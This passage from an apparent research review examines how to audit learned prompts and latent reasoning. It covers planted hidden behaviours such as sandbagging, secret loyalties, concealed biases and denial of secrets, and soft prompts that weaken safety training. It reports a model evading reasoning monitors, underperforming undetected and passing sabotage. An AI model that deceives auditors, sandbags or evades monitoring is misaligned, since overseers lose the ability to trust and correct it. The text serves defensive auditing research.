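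Karvonen and colleagues later got better results with more varied training. Their version of the test randomly assigned real foods and sports to invented people, so that names gave no clue. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and an explainer for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, so even the best was wrong about two times in three. The explainers had never received hidden states from the fine-tuned models before the test, so at least some of the facts must have come from those hidden states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason explainers are hard to evaluate, and finds faults in two of the three standard kinds of training data.

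Learned prompts would remove half of this problem. When a prompt consists only of vectors, there is no original text to reconstruct, so an explainer that correctly named the prompt's task from the hidden states at the prompt's positions would have learned the task from the vectors. But the explainer could still fill in details from its own knowledge, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn about Patchscopes. Li and colleagues' reverse test would work well for checking this. A researcher could train an explainer on documents that describe a fictional company's biased résumé prompt, show it a fair prompt from that company, and count how often it still reports the bias.

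### Reasoning in vectors

Ordinary reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words. Some experimental models instead produce vectors that they use in place of word embeddings. A method called Coconut uses the model's last hidden state as the next input, without choosing a word. A related method, CODI, first passes that state through a small extra network. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI also trains the model to match hidden states from a version that reasons in text.

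Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used both methods to train GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about a billion weights. Each model produced six reasoning vectors per question. Before reading the vectors, they checked whether the models needed them by ending the reasoning early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers were nearly always the same even with no reasoning vectors, so even a sensible reading of the vectors would not have explained the answers. The vectors did matter on arithmetic word problems, so the researchers read only the vectors from those problems.

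Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the reasoning vectors of the Coconut version of GPT-2 onto the vocabulary. In one problem, the model had to work out how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens included the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. To look for such solutions automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the top ten tokens for each vector and worked backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier.

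For this model, they found a complete correct solution in 93% of the problems it answered correctly, or 65% if numbers given in the question don't count as found. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% with the question's numbers and only 8% to 17% without, because their vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to compute them. Signs such as plus and times hardly ever appeared in any model, so a reader gets a list of numbers and has to work out how they fit together.

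To test whether ten tokens per vector were enough to find almost any solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions taken from other problems. They found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. But correct solutions also turned up in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In those cases a wrong solution was more strongly present, so a reviewer who stopped after finding the correct one would have wrongly expected a correct answer.

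Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched without knowing the solution. Their program guessed which calculation each vector held, then changed a number in the question to see whether the vector changed to match. With 4 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the 30 should become 40. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the program found a chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three such tests, and 93% when passing one was enough. It did much worse when the model's answer was wrong. The Llama version of Coconut scored up to 49 points lower than the GPT-2 version, so larger models may be harder to read. They say that even these tests don't prove that the model uses the steps.

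Projection probably does better here than on learned prompts because the reasoning vectors come out of the last layer, where the unembedding matrix normally applies, and because the models learned from solutions written in steps. A learned prompt has no comparable link to words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models with less training on written solutions might be much harder to read. Longer reasoning could also be hard to read. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), training with more reasoning vectors becomes unstable in both Coconut and CODI, and the vectors collapse into similar states. Projecting them would presumably return much the same words each time.

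### Is it safer to read closer to the output?

Khashabi and colleagues attribute wayward prompts partly to the model's depth, because each layer above the prompt can amplify a small difference between vectors. A hidden state has fewer layers above it than an input vector, so a reading of it seems less likely to mislead.

Counting does not support this, because at every layer many hidden states must share each short reading, just as many prompts share each projection. But depth can affect how differently the model behaves for two vectors with the same reading. After the final layer, only the unembedding matrix remains, so two final hidden states with the same top token must give the same most likely next token. This is not guaranteed for two input vectors with the same nearest word.

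The guarantee is narrow, however. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and one final state gives them scores of 2 and 1 while another gives 9 and 1. The top token is "yes" for both, but the probability of "no" is 27% for the first and 0.03% for the second. Learning about rare answers would require the whole list of probabilities. Even that list covers only the next token, and anyone can get it by running the model.

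A more basic difficulty is that the final hidden states at a learned prompt's own positions, which are the closest to the output, usually have no effect. In a left-to-right model, the final hidden state at each position serves only to predict the next token, and the model doesn't use those predictions while it is still processing the prompt. The prompt affects the answer through the layers below. The final states that affect the answer are at the positions where the model generates it, and they depend on the input.

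A model is not guaranteed to be less sensitive to small differences at its middle layers just because fewer layers remain, since a single layer can amplify a small difference enormously. Whether the middle layers are safer to read has to be measured.

The best evidence in favour comes from an experiment with vectors that lie between words, as those of learned prompts often do. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

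(1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from B to A as α increased. From a little over a third of the way up the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other at some value of α. Two inputs on either side of that value could be almost identical and have the same nearest word, yet the model would treat them as different countries. A reading from these later layers could tell them apart. This supports the argument, though only for pairs of country names. The researchers measured movement only along the line between the two countries, so hidden states that look alike on that line may differ in other ways.

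Other measurements are evidence against reading the vectors in the latest possible layer. In the last few layers, the Jacobian lens mostly shows the word the model is about to produce. For the question about legs, "spider" was visible only in earlier layers. Reading close to the output therefore gives more reliable information about what the model will say next, but less about why.

The choice of reading method may also matter more than the choice of layer. On Kongsomjit and colleagues' new classification tasks, their translator recovered far more from input vectors than InSPEcT did from hidden states, though only the translator had been trained to do this. None of these results shows how well any of the methods would work if the prompt's maker wanted the reading to look harmless.

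The arithmetic prompts for the small Qwen model would allow a fairer comparison of layers, since the prompts for adding and the prompts for multiplying all project to the same musical symbol. A researcher could apply the Jacobian lens to the hidden states at the prompts' positions in each layer and record the first layer, if any, where words for adding and multiplying appear. Swapping the directions for adding and multiplying would then show whether those directions affect the model's answers.

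## Testing behaviour directly, and audits with a known answer

A reviewer who has both the prompt and the model can find out what the prompt does without reading any vectors, by running the same inputs with and without the prompt and comparing the outputs. Any difference not due to random sampling comes from the prompt. Unlike reading the vectors, this measures the prompt's effect directly, but only on the inputs the reviewer tries.

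### Choosing what to compare with

A reviewer testing a learned prompt for a habit such as flattery can get a good comparison by running the model without any prompt. This works poorly for a résumé screener, because the model may not rank applicants at all without an instruction, and then every output will differ from those produced with the learned prompt. A better comparison in that case is a typed instruction to rank applicants by merit.

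To look for unfair treatment, the reviewer can also change one detail in each résumé and calculate

effect of the learned prompt = (drop in score under the learned prompt) − (drop in score under the typed instruction)

Suppose changing the postcode lowers an applicant's score from 72 to 58 under the learned prompt and from 70 to 67 under the typed instruction. The learned prompt then accounts for 11 of the 14 points lost, since the applicant would lose 3 under the typed instruction too. Scores vary from run to run, so the reviewer would average over many résumés.

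A maker can't pass this test by choosing which words the vectors project to, but the reviewer has to think to change the postcode.

### How many inputs are enough?

If unwanted behaviour occurs on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on one input in 1,000, the probability that 300 tests all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 0.74. Reducing that probability to 5% takes log 0.05 / log 0.999 tests, which is about 3,000. If the behaviour occurs on a small fraction q of inputs, the number is roughly 3/q, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 tests.

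After 3,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a prompt that ranks a million applicants could still mistreat several hundred of them. The formula also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones and that the tester recognises the behaviour every time. A tester who notices only half the cases needs twice as many tests.

A reading could greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose the prompt mistreats only applicants who list a certain hobby, which appears on one résumé in 200, and it mistreats one in five of them. The overall rate is then one in 1,000. A reviewer whose reading mentioned the hobby could test only résumés that include it, and 14 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

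The hint doesn't have to be reliable. If a reading method produced 100 hints and only one was right, testing them all would take 1,400 résumés, less than half as many as random testing needs. So a method that fails all four requirements could still be worth running. If testing confirms none of the hints, though, the reviewer has learned only that those hints were wrong.

### Forecasting from near misses

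An ordinary test records whether one answer was bad, so it doesn't distinguish an input that nearly produced the behaviour from one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each input's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour.

They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a test set to larger numbers of inputs. Their rule is that −log(−log p), where p is the riskiest input's probability, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so each tenfold increase in inputs shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 inputs typically has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third gives 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 inputs, and one more gives 13%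 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with making dangerous substances. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, about a third of the forecasts of the highest risk were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

A reviewer could make the same forecast with a learned prompt in place, if they can name the behaviour in advance. But the forecast would probably fail if the prompt had a deliberate trigger. When a prompt causes harm only if a particular phrase appears, ordinary inputs don't come close to causing that harm, so the forecast will be misleadingly low.

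A reviewer can also search automatically for inputs that cause trouble, instead of testing random ones. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used such searches to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour from language models. A search can find behaviour that random testing would take far too long to reach. But when it finds nothing, the reviewer has no formula like 3/q for working out how rare the behaviour must be.

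### Learned prompts as a measuring instrument

Evaluators can also train prompts of their own to find out how easily a model can be brought to show a behaviour. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, counts the vectors this takes:

conditional distance = the smallest n for which a trained prompt of n vectors brings the loss down to T

The tester chooses the threshold T. Where no threshold suggests itself, Nordby looks for the point at which more vectors stop helping.

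The experiments used small models. On a Pythia model with 410 million weights, one vector cut the loss for repeating a single token from 19.8 to 0.16, and four vectors cut it almost to zero. Chess was much harder. A model with 160 million weights was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, and even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves.

The experiment most relevant to safety tried to undo a model's chat training. Nordby trained prompts to make the chat version of TinyLlama predict ordinary web text again, and trained the same kind of prompt for the version from before chat training. The difference between the two versions' losses fell from 0.025 without prompts to 0.009 with 64 vectors each. In sample conversations, the prompted chat model was much more willing to comply with questionable requests. A short list of vectors can therefore weaken training that developers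 rely on for safety, at least in a model of this size.

A short distance means that anyone who can insert vectors can easily make the model produce the behaviour, so a platform that accepts prompts from strangers should test for it. By this measure Gemma-3-4B is very close to flattery and to wrong answers, since Hewitt and colleagues needed only one trained vector for each. But the distance doesn't show whether a particular supplier's prompt causes either behaviour.

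A long distance could in principle rule out some behaviours for the supplier's prompt. If no prompt of fewer than 100 vectors can make a model behave in some way, a prompt of 20 vectors can't either. In practice the evaluator knows only that training failed to find a shorter prompt. Most of Nordby's runs stopped before they had converged, and on a pathfinding task 64 vectors sometimes did worse than 16. The distance is also based on average performance on a task, whereas a biased résumé prompt has to cause misbehaviour only occasionally.

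### Audits with a planted behaviour

To measure how often a method finds hidden behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. So they train a model to behave in an unwanted way and to hide it, then ask other people, or another model, to identify the behaviour. In an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting the way its answers were rewarded.

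Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Two were like those in Karvonen and colleagues' tests: a word that the model only hinted at, and encoded instructions that it followed. The third was the user's gender, which the model assumed when giving advice but denied knowing. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

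The best tools did not use vectors. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another had the model write the user's side of the conversation. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these tools succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but nearly every tool failed on the secret word.

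The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did better than the model's answers alone but worse than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case its hidden states may not contain the secret either. They also took the same readings from models that had no secret. Those readings gave no benefit, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful readings therefore reflected what the models had learned.

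### Did internal readings add anything to questioning?

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, training each in four ways to produce 56 models. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one right guess counted as success.

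| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation and writing the user's turns, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and any one of these three, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
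| Conversation and a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. Without it, the three techniques barely helped, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Five of the tools, including the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation explainers, read or changed the model's hidden states. How much they helped depended on the model's training, which included either a weaker or a stronger form of training against confessing. With the weaker form, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but barely changed the rate on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger form, the investigator did slightly worse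 with the tools than with conversation alone.

In one case, a reading helped by suggesting what to ask about. Some models criticised AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Ordinary conversation revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to regulation and government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the behaviour in 8 runs. Activation explainers led to 14 successes, and prefilling with the helper model to 15, so the investigator could have done at least as well without any internal reading.

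The planted behaviour most like the résumé screener's was a bias toward Anthropic researchers. These models gave the researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped find this bias. Sheshadri and colleagues had taken the sparse-autoencoder, logit-lens and explainer readings while the model processed 50 general questions, which probably did little to make it represent an Anthropic researcher. Using the tool that had the model write the user's turns, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tried the same questions while posing as an employee of other laboratories.

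An investigator can also fail to follow up a useful hint. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It is unclear whether a person would have done better.

### Decoys and narrow triggers

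None of AuditBench's 56 models is harmless, so it measures detection but not false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included decoys. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were deliberately underperforming.

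Without training the models, the team judged one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and flagged all three decoys, mainly because they relied on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the models' odd habits looked suspicious. Probes for deception correctly flagged one underperformer but also raised false alarms. When the team could also train the models, they judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both underperformers, but it sometimes improved the decoys too.

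Five models are too few for a reliable error rate. Still, the result is a reason for caution about learned prompts, because a harmless prompt can also have strange side effects. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training to every model, since they found underperformance easier to remove than to detect. The corresponding step for a learned prompt would be to replace it with text that people can understand.

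Behaviour with a narrow trigger is even harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in support of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Auditors tried five techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, and collected 30 answers from each model per technique. The auditors found nothing, even when they knew the triggering condition. When they knew the politician's name, their success rate was between 0 and 17%, depending on the model and technique.

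So the wrong half of a hint did not help auditors here. When auditors knew both halves, automated audits brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of attempts on the three main models. But they also got similar-looking answers in 70% of attempts on one model that had no planted loyalty. Instructions detailed enough to bring out a hidden behaviour may also produce it where it didn't exist, so a reviewer who follows up a reading should also ask the model the same questions without the learned prompt.

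### Training a little to see what comes easily

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by trying to teach it. They train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly more easily than one that doesn't. They measure

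recovered share = score after training a few of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new questions.

In one experiment, five models misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of questioning, with 100 answers each, couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the behaviour, but training 5% of the weights could. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, a Qwen model's known tendency to claim falsely that it had run code. With 5% of the weights trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0 for two others that earlier searches hadn't found in the model.

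Unlike random testing or questioning, the method doesn't require the tester to know what triggers the behaviour, but it does require examples of the behaviour. If the share of weights is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, the controls learn just as well. The best share varied between behaviours, and an auditor wouldn't know it in advance. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses hidden behaviour or raises false alarms.

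### What carries over to learned prompts

None of these audits involved learned prompts, either as the thing under inspection or as a tool. The hidden behaviour always came from the model's weights, and in most cases researchers had changed those weights to plant it. The success rates therefore can't be applied to learned prompts, though some of the lessons probably can.

A learned prompt is easier to audit in one respect, because the reviewer can remove it and use the same model without the prompt as a perfect control. AuditBench's investigator had no such control.

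A learned prompt also makes it clearer where to look. Cywiński and colleagues' readings sometimes failed because the model could refuse without using its secret. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states at a learned prompt's positions don't depend on the input that follows, so they must already encode anything the prompt will do under a rare condition. Nobody has shown that the available tools can read that information.

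Questioning the model may work less well, because many learned prompts make it answer with a label or a score. It might reply "suitable" to every question, for example. A reviewer could try prefilling the answer or asking the question before the prompt takes effect, but nobody seems to have measured how well either works.

In a counterpart to Kane and colleagues' method, a reviewer could leave the supplier's prompt in place, train a few extra vectors on examples of unfair ranking, and repeat this with an honest prompt for the same task. If the supplier's prompt needed fewer extra vectors, that would be a reason to investigate it. This would apply Nordby's measure of a model to someone else's prompt, but it is only a proposal.

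An audit designed for learned prompts would be fairly quick to set up. Kongsomjit and colleagues took about three days to train 5,500 prompts and a translator on them. Someone could plant hidden exceptions in a few hundred such prompts, add harmless prompts that cause odd behaviour, and give the whole set to teams with different tools.

### Watching the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike a test before release, such a monitor runs on every input people send, so it can catch rare behaviour when it happens. The monitor works only if the reasoning contains evidence of the misbehaviour.

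That evidence may be getting scarcer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it underperformed on evaluations without being caught and sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors.

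OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It still concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

Reading a learned prompt's vectors is one possible safety check, but it could fail together with monitoring the model's reasoning. A maker can add a term to the loss that trains the prompt to produce harmless-looking reasoning, just as easily as one that trains it to have a harmless projection. If the prompt makes the model return a single label, there is no reasoning to monitor.

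### The methods against the four requirements

In this table, "untested" means nobody has measured the method on learned prompts with known harmful effects. "Models" means the evidence comes from tests of models without a learned prompt.

| Method | Detection | Few false alarms | Rare effects | Hostile maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Untested, probably poor | Untested, probably poor | Untested, probably poor | Fails: the maker can choose the text |
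| Generated description | Untested, but found signs of shortcuts in SNLI prompts | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Plug-in test of a reading | Untested, but promising for habits in every answer | Untested | Untested, and averages would hide them | Untested, and a true but incomplete text could pass |
| Readings of hidden states | Models: helped on some, not on others | Models: probes flagged harmless decoys | Models: no help in finding bias toward one group | Models: no help after stronger training against confessing |
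| Comparison with and without the prompt | Direct, on the inputs tried | Untested, and some differences are harmless | Needs about 3/q random inputs | Untested, and a narrow trigger would escape random inputs |
| Questioning the model | Models: 36% to 58% in AuditBench | Models: auditors flagged three of three decoys | Models: 0% for a narrow loyalty until auditors knew the name | Models: harder after stronger training against confessing |
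| Training a few weights | Models: separated those tested from controls | Untested | Models: worked without the trigger, given examples of the behaviour | Untested |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Untested | Untested | Untested, but covers every input in use | Models: Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to |
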